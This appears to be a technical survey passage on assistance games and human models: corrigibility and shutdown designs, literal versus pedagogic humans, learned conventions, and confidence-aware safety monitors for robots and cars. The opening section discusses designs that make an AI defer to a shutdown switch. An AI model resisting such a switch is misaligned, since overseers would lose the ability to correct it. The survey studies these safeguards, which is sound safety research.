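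Other designs try to make deference independent of how reliable the AI thinks the human is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that already aims to maximize the human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with five separate ones, including rewards for deferring to humans, keeping the switch usable, and doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that the task can't outweigh deference. The paper's guarantee allows for some error in learning each part and limits the probability that the AI violates any safety property. Benavoli and colleagues also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, though they note that this priority would be hard to learn from data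 about people's preferences.

Such a design could have stopped Carey's faulty AI if the error was only in the task reward. An AI with this design would also obey a person who presses the switch by mistake, including the toddler in the self-driving car.

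## Misreading actions meant to inform the AI

People can tell an AI what they want through their actions as well as through orders. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may take a longer route, repeat a step or leave something undone to make their goal clearer. A literal human acts only to achieve the goal, while a pedagogic human also chooses actions that reveal it. The same action can mean different things depending on which kind of human takes it, so an AI that mistakes one for the other may infer the wrong goal.

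People behave differently when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. On trials where the choice of route could reveal the goal early, the teachers took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others. The teachers did this even though reaching the goal was enough to show where it was.

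People also change their behavior to teach machines. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, players who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained it. An AI that doesn't account for this change may overestimate how much people would normally pay for fairness.

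### Grass or pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and must learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that walking there is allowed.

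Suppose the robot starts with equal odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the human is literal, becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that the human is teaching, becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If these assumptions are wrong, the literal robot is less sure than it could be, while the pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is off limits and is wrong a third of the time.

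To put numbers on this, suppose that the robot loses 1 if it acts on a wrong conclusion, and that it can first ask about the grass at a cost of 0.1. The literal robot asks whenever it sees someone on the pavement, while the pedagogic robot never asks. Their average results are

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | −0.05 | 0 |
| Literal human | −0.075 | −0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write H0 and R0 for the literal human and robot, H1 and R1 for the pedagogic ones, and U for the average payoff. Then

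U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 does at least as well with the literal robot as H0 does.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

The proof places no conditions on the task, and the human can be irrational in any way that satisfies the proof's middle line. But that line fails if the human's attempts to teach confuse the robot. The other two lines hold only if the robot computes an exact best response to a human who behaves exactly as modeled.

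Milli and Dragan conclude that pairing a pedagogic robot with a literal human is the worse mismatch, and that literal robots may therefore be safer. This ranking supports literal robots less than it seems to, because the two mismatched pairs differ in both the human and the robot. A designer can choose only the robot, so the choice depends on how much worse each robot does than the other with each kind of person. In the grass example, the literal robot does worse by 0.05 with a pedagogic human, and the pedagogic robot does worse by 0.175 with a literal one. The pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. With other payoffs, this threshold can be much lower even when the ranking is the same.

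### Sixty people on colored tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from another experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colors was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. Participants in the literal condition earned points only for their own moves. Those in the pedagogic condition also earned whatever a learner scored on a different grid after watching them, and they often wandered through several safe colors or walked in loops over safe tiles.

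Both robots began with equal odds on the eight reward functions and ended by guessing the one they found most likely. As the ranking predicts, the literal robot guessed right more often with people who were trying to teach than the pedagogic robot did with people who weren't. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach. That difference could be due to chance, so we can safely conclude only that the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one with both groups.

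The pedagogic robot did do better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so its trouble with real teachers came from how they differ from the model. One difference is that some people in the pedagogic condition didn't teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in that condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

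Milli and Dragan built a model in which a person picks each action pedagogically with some probability and literally otherwise. With that probability set to one half, the model predicted the teachers' moves far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model, but the pedagogic robot guessed no better when it used this model.

A model that predicts people better can even lead to worse inferences about their goals, because inference depends only on how the probability of an action differs from one goal to another. Suppose someone nearly always keeps to the left side of a path. A model that includes this habit but misjudges how often they cross permitted grass may predict their walks better than a model that omits the habit but gets the crossings right. But the person keeps left whether or not the grass is allowed, so modeling the habit doesn't help a robot learn whether it is allowed.

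Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts human behavior better can be worse at inferring rewards. Their example has nine demonstrations of two possible rewards. One model matches the frequencies of the demonstrations exactly, and the other predicts them less well. After applying Bayes' rule, the better predictor gives the nine true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, and the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints the second figure, but 0.148 follows from the probabilities it lists.) The example also relies on a wrong prior. The robot starts with equal odds, although one reward occurs twice as often as the other in the data, and the worse model's mistake happens to compensate for this. If the prior and the human model are both exactly right, no other model does better on average. Predictive accuracy becomes an unreliable guide when every available model is wrong, as is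 usual. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, since better prediction can lower the upper limit on the error while the error itself increases.

The experiment used a single task, and the participants believed they were teaching another person. People may teach a robot differently, particularly once they see what it fails to understand.

### Mismatched partners in a kitchen

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) solves assistance games thousands of times faster than earlier methods, which made it possible to study games where teaching takes more elaborate forms. In the paper's cooking task, a human and a robot each add one ingredient or wait at every step, and both score 1 if they end up with the recipe the human wants. Suppose the robot has started with meat, and the recipe is either a sandwich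 or a tomato soup that also contains bread. A human who wants soup and is trying to teach the robot adds tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich waits, because bread is in both recipes and adding it might confuse the robot. Waiting adds nothing to the meal, but a robot that expects to be taught will infer from it that the human wants a sandwich.

They then tested each combination of the human's actual behavior and the behavior the robot assumed, using three ingredients and four recipes. "Noisy" here means Boltzmann-rational, and all the humans are simulated. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish.

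| Actual human | Robot assumes pedagogic | Robot assumes noisy pedagogic | Robot assumes literal | Robot assumes noisy literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Noisy pedagogic | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| Literal | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Noisy literal | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

For noisy humans, the four relevant success rates are 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409, which match Milli and Dragan's order. For humans who make no mistakes, they are 1, 1, 0.698 and 0.743, so the last two are reversed. The table has one other apparent exception: with a noisy pedagogic human, the robot that assumed a literal human had a success rate of 0.972, while the robot with the correct model had 0.969.

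Neither exception is convincing. The paper doesn't give the number of games, and the margins it prints beside these shares are about as wide as the spread of individual successes and failures, so they don't measure the uncertainty of the averages. The gap between 0.698 and 0.743 would exceed sampling noise only with about 760 or more games per cell, and the gap between 0.969 and 0.972 only with about 24,000. If the robot with the correct model plays an exact best response, a real exception is impossible, so even if there were enough games to rule out noise, the gaps would point to an inexact solution rather than a flaw in the theorem.

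The table also bears on which robot a designer should choose. When humans were noisy, the success rate fell by 0.217 if the robot took a teacher literally, but by only 0.075 if it mistook a literal human for a teacher. The grass example showed the reverse, although both results fit the ranking. The human's behavior affected success more than the choice of robot did. Success averaged over the robots ranged from 0.94 with a perfect teacher to 0.41 with a noisy literal human, while success averaged over the humans ranged only from 0.66 to 0.77 across the robots. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion to make robots easier to teach rather than have them assume more about their teachers.

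Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with both a pedagogic and a literal robot. The pedagogic robot was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, so people may well teach a robot that isn't expecting it. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to learn from a teacher, and ten of the 12 had a technical background, so the pilot is weak evidence of how untrained users would behave.

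### When a literal robot cannot be steered

Lazarski and Fisac reply to the case for literal robots with an example in which literal interpretation leaves the human powerless. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the human going first. The wide shape requires both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape requires one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The human wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns that goal a prior probability of only 0.25.

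She puts her block at the side. A literal human who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The robot's odds for the wide shape double from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 0.4. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top, and they build the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, with the same result.

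Lazarski and Fisac call the limit of 0.4 an inference ceiling. If the true goal has prior probability b and k equally good first actions, and the only other goal has m, including all k of these, then a literal robot's belief in the true goal after seeing one of them can't exceed

m b / [m b + k (1 − b)].

For the wide shape, k = 1 and m = 2, so the ceiling is 2b / (1 + b). It stays below one half whenever b is below one-third. The limit already assumes a human who never makes mistakes, so a higher β doesn't raise it. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible because she can't change its mind in time. (Unlike the off-switch game, this one gives her no way to stop the robot.)

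Their remedy works through four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is the literal human, who plans as if working alone.
- R1 is the literal robot, which assumes H0 and follows the Boltzmann formula when choosing its response.
- H2 is the pedagogic human, who works out how R1 would respond to each action and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is the robot that people would actually use. It assumes H2 and picks the best response.

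Lazarski and Fisac call R3 pragmatic, and it corresponds to Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot.

R1's occasional mistakes give someone who wants the wide shape a reason to signal. If R1 always chose what it thought best, she would score 0 whatever she did. With a β of 1, R1 responds to a block at the side by adding another one there 40% of the time. Someone who wants the wide shape then expects 0.80 from placing her block at the side and −0.24 from placing it on top. Someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top. Each goal has its own best action, so R3 can treat a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape. If H2 never errs, R3 becomes certain of her goal after one action, however small that goal's prior probability was.

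This certainty depends on how reliably H2 acts on her preference. If her β is also 1, R3's belief in the wide shape rises only to about 0.40, which is no higher than the literal robot's maximum. If her β is 5, it reaches about 0.86. The preference can also be tiny. If R1 has a β of 10, someone who wants the wide shape gains only 0.036 by signaling.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if the game is action-separable. In an action-separable game, every goal has best signals for H2 that no other goal shares, and signaling loses no reward, so the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The class is fairly narrow because it excludes any game with more goals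 than human actions and any game where a helpful signal requires a detour that reduces the reward.

The theorem covers a human who reasons exactly like H2. Lazarski and Fisac go further and argue that pragmatic robots respond more to human cues "regardless of modeling accuracy", which would give people more control and reduce overconfidence. Their block-building game is simple enough to check this by pairing each robot with each human. With a prior of 0.25 and humans who make no mistakes, the average scores are

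| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The claim about control holds in this game for anyone who knows the code. With the pragmatic robot, the human can always get the wide shape by placing a block at the side, or the tall one by placing it on top. The robot doesn't need to understand much for this, because it puts its own block at the side in both cases and leaves the decision to the human.

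The claim about overconfidence fails for literal humans. When a literal human puts a block at the side, the pragmatic robot is certain that they want the wide shape, and it is wrong 60% of the time. The literal robot correctly gives the tall shape a 60% chance. In a longer task, a pragmatic robot that had completely ruled out the tall shape couldn't learn from later actions that it was wrong.

Which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach. If the wide shape has a prior of 0.25, the pragmatic robot does better when more than a third of people teach. If the prior is only 0.05, the pragmatic robot gains 0.1 with teachers and loses 0.85 with literal people, so it does better only when more than about 89% of people teach. The pragmatic robot lets teachers steer it toward a rare goal, but it does worse for literal people with common goals.

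In their test, Lazarski and Fisac compute the robots' beliefs for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. The results confirm the algebra, but no people took part, and the test doesn't pair the pragmatic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't settle whether always reading people literally has a drawback, but the example shows that it does. Whether real users would discover the code, and how soon, remains untested.

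### Learning the code through play

An AI can learn a code with people instead of assuming that they already use a particular one. In the repeated games studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant needs no theory of why the human acts as they do. It keeps a separate record for each human action, tries various responses, and gradually favors those that have earned the most. The algorithm has the human keep to one plan for long stretches so that the assistant has time to learn it, and the assistant has to adapt quickly after each change of plan.

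Such learning can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall from the guaranteed 63% of the best result shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so reducing it tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds. A faster method again relies on a shared convention, with the human and the AI agreeing beforehand on how sequences of human actions stand for plans. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

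The 63% figure comes from the difficulty of designing a good code. When a person has fewer actions than possible goals, the pair has to choose a few responses that together serve as many goals as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. They also proved that learning can fail altogether if each new goal may depend on the play so far. With three goals and two signals, the pair can then lose at least a sixth of the one point available per round, however long they play.

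The assistant can do without a model of the human only if it sees the reward after every round, but in most assistance games only the human knows how good the outcome was. If the reward comes from the person's ratings, the assistant needs a model of how people rate, and that model can also be misspecified.

Conventions that AI systems develop among themselves don't necessarily match human ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often plays actually failed. The actual failure rate was lower by 26 percentage points for people, 22 for the AI agents trained to read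 the most into hints, and under 2 for agents trained to take hints literally.

The largest gaps between people and agents involved hints that point to a card other than the one they describe. When people played a card right after a color hint about a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicts, compared with 14 for the most advanced agents. Such plays make up under 3% of the total. These agents scored higher than the average human game did, so they aren't weak players. They have different conventions and would probably miss a human partner's indirect hint. The human players came from a community that teaches its conventions, so newcomers to the game may not give such hints.

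Even after practicing together, a person and an AI can still misunderstand each other more often than two people or two AIs do. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures so that their partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each pair saw the same ten figures five times. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 models, but only from 54% to about 70% when a person played with GPT-5.

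People tended to compare a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed its shapes. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. Jones and colleagues then told the model to use short comparisons, as people do. It became more likely to reuse successful descriptions, and accuracy improved a little, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still did clearly worse than pairs of people.

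## Robots that check their predictions of people as they move

Several times a second, a robot moving among people can compare its predictions with what they do. If someone keeps walking toward the door as predicted, the robot can continue to rely on its model of human behavior. If they turn around, it can slow down or keep its distance. The main methods date from 2016 to 2022. They help when the robot detects its error in time, and much of the later work is about what happens when it doesn't.

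### When the other driver doesn't yield

The interaction-aware car that Sadigh and colleagues designed in 2016 takes the other driver's response into account by choosing its own actions u_R to maximize

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), where u_H*(x, u_R) is the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

Here x is the state of the road, u_H is the human driver's actions, and R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's reward functions. The car's plan appears twice because it affects the result both directly and through the driver's response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response. In Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, the human reward function comes from people's behavior in a driving simulator. It is a weighted sum of features such as distances to other cars and the edges of the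 road.

If the car treats the other driver as a moving obstacle, it merges behind them. Sadigh and colleagues found that a car that predicts the driver's response merges in front instead, relying on them to brake. Their user study suggests that real drivers respond as intended, so the car's model of them is often right.

Merging ahead of a human driver can be unsafe if the car's model wrongly predicts that the human will brake. Suppose the human is driving at 20 m/s and the car pulls in 10 m ahead at 15 m/s. If the human brakes at 2 m/s², the two speeds match after 2.5 seconds, with 3.75 m of the gap left. If the human doesn't brake, the cars collide after two seconds. The car can still avoid a collision by accelerating, but it needs at least 2.5 m/s² if it detects the error after one second and 5 m/s² if it detects it after 1.5 seconds. A car that expected no cooperation would have merged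 behind the human and avoided this risk.

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, had a collision of this kind on February 14, 2016. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), one of its cars had stopped behind sandbags near the curb and was moving back toward the center of the lane at about 2 miles per hour when it hit the side of a passing bus going 15. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver expected the same. Google then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This corrects one error in the human model, but it doesn't help a car detect other errors in time to stop.

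Better planning can make errors in predicting people more harmful. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that autonomous cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners drew on game theory, even though people aren't perfectly rational. A car that expects other drivers to give way has more reason to cut in.

### Treating β as confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues proposed that a robot should estimate how well its human model predicts a person's movements and become more cautious when the predictions are poor. In their quadcopter's model, a walking person heads for a known goal by the most direct route. The value of each step is the negative of the sum of its length and the remaining straight-line distance to the goal. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities.

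If the goal is 5 m away, a 1 m step straight toward it has a value of −1 − 4 = −5, and a 1 m step sideways has a value of about −6.1. When β is 10, the sideways step is about 60,000 times less likely than the direct one. When β is 0.05, it is only 5% less likely. The robot therefore predicts a narrow path to the goal if β is high, but predicts that the person could go almost anywhere nearby if β is low.

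β normally measures how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure model confidence. Someone who steps around a coffee spill is perfectly rational, but if the robot doesn't know about the spill, its model explains their steps badly. A low β describes this situation well enough for planning, without the robot having to work out what it has missed.

The robot considers about ten values of β and updates its belief b in each of them after every observed action:

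b_new(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′), where the sum runs over all the values β′.

The robot then predicts the person's position step by step, weighting the prediction from each β by its current belief in that β. It can estimate the person's goal at the same time if there is a short list of candidates. Between observations, the robot moves its beliefs slightly back toward equal weights, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. Without this step, the robot could become so confident after several minutes of predictable behavior that it would be slow to react when the person's behavior changed.

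### Three surprises in a row

Suppose the robot considers only two levels of confidence, high and low, and starts with a belief of 0.9 in high confidence. The person then does something that has a probability of 0.1 under high confidence and 0.5 under low. The odds in favor of high confidence fall from 9 to 9 × 0.1/0.5 = 1.8, so the robot's belief in high confidence drops to 0.64. Each further action with the same probabilities divides the odds by five again.

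Suppose also that the low-confidence prediction gives the person a 5% chance of stepping into the robot's path, while the high-confidence prediction gives almost no chance.

| Surprises so far | Belief in high confidence | Estimated chance that the person steps into the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 4.7% |

The robot may still be safe even if the danger comes before the third surprise. With a limit of 1%, it abandons this path after the first surprise, when it still rates its model as probably right. But if the low-confidence prediction had put the chance at 1.5%, the estimate would be 0.5% after one surprise and 1.1% after two, so the robot would stay on the path until the second surprise.

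The update can't help if the person's first unexpected move is the step into the robot's path. Until then, the robot estimates the risk at 0.5%, though it may be 5% for this person. That estimate is the correct average if one person in ten behaves unpredictably. If half do, the average risk is 2.5%, and the robot exceeds its limit before it has observed anything. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot's initial belief as well as on its human model.

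The robot also has little time to adjust. If it gets one informative observation every half second, a person walking at 1 m/s covers 1.5 m before the third surprising observation. The quadcopter moves at no more than 0.25 m/s along each axis, so it could cover less than 0.4 m along any of them in that time. Measuring more often doesn't necessarily help, because repeated measurements of a single stride are not independent evidence.

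The robot's confidence in its predictions depends more on how surprising each action is than on how many surprises there are. A step directly away from the only goal the robot knows about can destroy its confidence at once, but an ambiguous action hardly changes it. In the merging example, a driver who is about to yield and a distracted one may look the same for the first second, because neither has braked yet. By the time the robot can tell them apart, the gap is already closing.

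One remedy is for the robot to gather evidence before relying on its prediction. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the car choose actions that reveal a driver's style or attention, such as inching forward at an intersection to see whether the other car lets it through. They found that this worked much better than passive observation. Such probing is safest when the car can still reverse the action, as it can at an intersection but not halfway through a merge.

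### What the 1% certificate covers

A quadcopter doesn't follow its plan exactly, because of inertia and wind. Fisac and colleagues therefore combine their predictions with FaSTrack, a method that computes in advance how far the robot can stray from any planned path under bounded disturbances, and provides a controller that keeps it within that distance. This guarantees that the robot stays inside a box around each planned position, provided that the model of its flight is right. The planner enlarges the 0.3 m square that it keeps clear around a person by the size of this box. If the box is 0.2 m wide, for example, the square becomes 0.5 m wide.

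For each point on a candidate path, the planner adds up the predicted probability that the person will be inside the enlarged square at that moment, and rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%. Fisac and colleagues proved that, for any tracking error within the box, the chance of a collision at that moment is no higher than this total.

The certificate covers each moment separately. For the whole path, the planner uses the highest single-moment probability, which is a lower bound on the true risk. If a path has ten points with a 1% risk each, the total risk could range from 1%, if the same movements by the person cause all ten collisions, to 10%, if different movements cause each one. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic. They expect replanning to compensate, since the robot can abandon a path when its estimated risk rises, but this again requires the warning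 to come early enough.

The certificate also assumes that the robot's estimate of the person's position is correct and that the person doesn't react to the robot. The second assumption is reasonable for a tiny drone programmed to stay out of people's way. It is also harmless when people's reactions make a collision less likely, but a collision becomes more likely if someone steps aside in the same direction as the robot.

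A robot with very low confidence still has a human model. At β = 0, the modeled person picks a new direction at random at every step. With half-second steps at 1 m/s, such a person typically ends up about 1.2 m from the start after three seconds, while someone who walks steadily to a goal the robot doesn't know about covers 3 m. Lower confidence spreads the prediction around the person's current position, but the robot can still greatly underestimate the chance of a long, straight walk in an unexpected direction.

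This may explain one result of the tests. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying among them, with β either fixed at 0.05, fixed at 10, or estimated during the flight (the adaptive robot). When people walked directly to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot was the fastest and almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to people, including the one whose confidence was always low (β = 0.05). When people walked to an unknown goal, the three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot finished several seconds sooner.

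These are good results for a method that adjusts a single number. They don't test the 1% figure, though, because even 48 independent trials without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of 6%. The simulated robot also flew among recorded people, who couldn't react to it.

### Backward reachable tubes

A robot can also compute the set of states it must never enter, called a backward reachable tube. From any state in the tube, a person who does the worst possible thing could cause a collision within a given time, whatever the robot does. A safety monitor lets the robot follow its ordinary plan outside the tube and takes over at the boundary with the action that best avoids a collision.

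Suppose a robot car follows a human driver, both at 20 m/s, and neither can steer around the other. The human can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the robot at up to 6 m/s². In an emergency stop the human needs 25 m and the robot 33.3 m, so any gap below 8.3 m is in the tube. If the monitor assumes the human will never brake harder than 3 m/s², it calculates that the robot can always stop in less distance than the human and that every gap is safe.

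The full tube protects against anything a driver could physically do, but it makes the robot stop for collisions that no ordinary driver would cause. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, shrink the tube when people behave as predicted and enlarge it when they don't. Their human model is a Stackelberg game in which the human may be the leader or the follower. The robot works as follows:

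1. It compares the human's recent driving with what a leader and a follower would have done, and updates its beliefs about the role and about β by Bayes' rule. β can be 0.1, 1 or 20.
2. It predicts the human's possible trajectories for the next two seconds and discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the strongest and weakest acceleration and steering in the trajectories that remain, and looks up a tube for a human who stays within those limits.

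When the confidence β is low, all trajectories become about equally likely, so few are excluded and the tube approaches its full size. Because the model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, its low-confidence predictions also cover a driver who steadily does something unexpected, which the random steps in the quadcopter's model do not.

In simulations of a car merging into a roundabout, Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with one that always used the full tube. The planner always assumed the human would follow, so the monitor had to correct the planner's mistakes. The override rate is how often the monitor took over.

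| Simulated driver | Override rate, full tube | Override rate, adaptive tube |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game rationally | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays the game with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions in any of these tests. The adaptive monitor intervened much less often than the full monitor when the human model was right, and nearly as often when the model was wrong.

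Tian and colleagues then removed the confidence estimate, so that the monitor kept relying on the game-theoretic model. With the distracted driver, the override rate fell from 41.7 to 11.3 and the collision rate rose from 0 to 25. The paper defines the collision rate as a number of interactions but also calls it a percentage. Each test had only 20 interactions, so the figure is almost certainly 25%, or five collisions. With so few trials, the adaptive monitor's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, but the difference is large enough to suggest that checking the model matters.

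Another version kept the confidence estimate but used a human model that ignored the robot, as Fisac and colleagues' model does. It had no collisions with a rational driver, but its override rate was 24.7, slightly worse than with the full tube. The driver was responding to the robot, so the model kept making wrong predictions and confidence stayed low. A confidence estimate can limit the harm from a bad human model, but it doesn't make the model's predictions more accurate.

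Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 interactions between real drivers. The adaptive tube was much smaller than the full tube and flagged fewer of these interactions as unsafe. This shows that the full tube is stricter than ordinary driving. Because the recorded drivers couldn't respond to the robot, the replay doesn't establish that the adaptive tube would have prevented crashes.

The adaptive tube has a weakness that doesn't show up in the averages. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has high confidence in its model and follows the human at 5 m, which is safe according to the current tube. The human brakes hard, confidence falls, and the tube expands to cover every gap below 8.3 m. The robot is now inside the tube, and no action is certain to avoid a collision. Enlarging the tube restores the guarantee only if the robot is still outside the larger tube.

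The tube's time limit also affects which gaps it includes. In the example, the robot loses only 4 m of its gap over two seconds of hard braking, so a two-second tube leaves out a starting gap of 5 m, even though the collision follows soon afterward.

### Checking a learned predictor

Many newer cars use neural networks instead of a reward function to predict what other drivers will do. Such a network has no β, but Nakamura and Bansal (2022) added one to a network called Trajectron++ in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. Trajectron++ predicts a bell curve for a driver's steering and another for their acceleration, and Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance of each curve by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at their lowest value, 0.03, the curves are almost six times as wide. They update β with Bayes' rule in the usual way.

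They then compute a forward reachable tube, the set of all positions the human could reach within three seconds using the predicted range of actions. Recomputing it whenever β changes would take too long, so they trained another neural network in advance to output the tube for any range of actions. A collision check takes about four milliseconds.

The method was tested on two recorded scenes that are rare in the training data. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the robot car approaches at 21 m/s. Trajectron++ first predicts that the driver will stay put or move slowly. Without the confidence estimate, the robot car detects the danger 10.49 m before the stop line, but it needs 22 m to stop even at maximum braking, so it hits the other car. With the estimate, it detects the danger 52.46 m before the line, two seconds earlier, and stops comfortably. In the other scene,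 a driver passes a stop sign too soon, and the confidence estimate again prevents a crash.

The two seconds are a real gain, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand on these same two scenes, so the result shows that the method can work, not how often it does. The tube is also less protective than its name suggests, because they keep it small by including only the middle 7.5% of each predicted curve. Even at the lowest confidence, the range widens to only about 41% of the original curve. The tube does account for a human holding the most extreme of these actions for three seconds, which adds some protection, but a driver can still leave it without doing anything unusual by Trajectron++'s predictions.

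### Planning for late or mistaken inference

The methods from 2018 to 2022 react after confidence drops. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also has the robot plan for how its beliefs could change. For example, a car may be unsure whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s in the direction of crossing, or a Segway rider, who moves at up to 8 m/s. If the car's belief that the person is a Segway rider falls below 0.2, it stops guarding against the higher speed. But it computes its tube over positions and beliefs together, so it avoids situations where it couldn't respond in time if a Segway rider became plausible again.

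The guarantee assumes that, at every moment, the person's next action fits at least one type to which the robot assigns a belief of 0.2 or more. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. It requires the robot to assign enough belief to a type that allows a dangerous action before the person takes that action. The earlier example of three surprises violates this assumption if only the low-confidence model allows the first surprising action, because the robot's belief in that model starts at 0.1.

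Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with people who satisfied the hypothesis, and 1,000 with people whose actions could fit types with a probability as low as 0.05.

| Method | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis violated | Average time, hypothesis holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Ignores unlikely types, without planning for changes in belief | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
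| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |

A robot that plans for changes in belief is as safe as one that guards against everything, and about a quarter faster, as long as the hypothesis holds. If the hypothesis is false, the robot loses most of its safety advantage over one that ignores unlikely types.

The same idea can make it safer for a robot to influence people. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) allow a robot to influence a person only while it has a backup action that keeps both safe. A merging car with this rule could edge into the lane to see whether the other driver brakes, but it couldn't commit to a gap that would open only if that driver braked. Pandya and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation of a person and a robot arm working at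 the same table.

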